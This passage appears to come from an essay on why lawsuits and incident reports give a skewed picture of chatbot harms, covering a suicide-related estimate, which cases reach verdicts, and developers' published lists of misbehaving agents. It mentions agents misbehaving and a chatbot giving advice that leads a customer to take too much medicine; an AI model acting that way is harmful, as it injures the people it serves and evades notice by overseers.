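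The Raine family quotes another figure that is easy to misread, Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week may have talked to ChatGPT about suicide and then died. He calculated this by assuming that 10% of the roughly 15,000 people who die by suicide each week use ChatGPT, so the estimate doesn't show whether the chatbot raised or lowered their risk.

Lawyers prefer cases with a sympathetic victim, a rich defendant and a written record. Chatbot conversations leave unusually complete records, so courts may see more cases about them than about AI systems that quietly reject job applicants. Companies have reason to settle when the evidence against them is strong, so the cases that reach a verdict tend to be those where the evidence is less clear. A developer that wins most of its trials may therefore still have been at fault in most of its disputes.

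Incident reports have a similar problem. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, according to *Fortune*, and Anthropic had published its own list. A developer that publishes nothing may have safer agents, or it may not be looking for misbehavior. If regulators and customers punish the companies that report the most incidents, companies will have good reason to report fewer.

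Small harms leave almost no record. A customer who takes slightly too much medicine on a chatbot's advice and feels ill for a day may never discover the cause, and neither the pharmacy nor the developer will hear about it.
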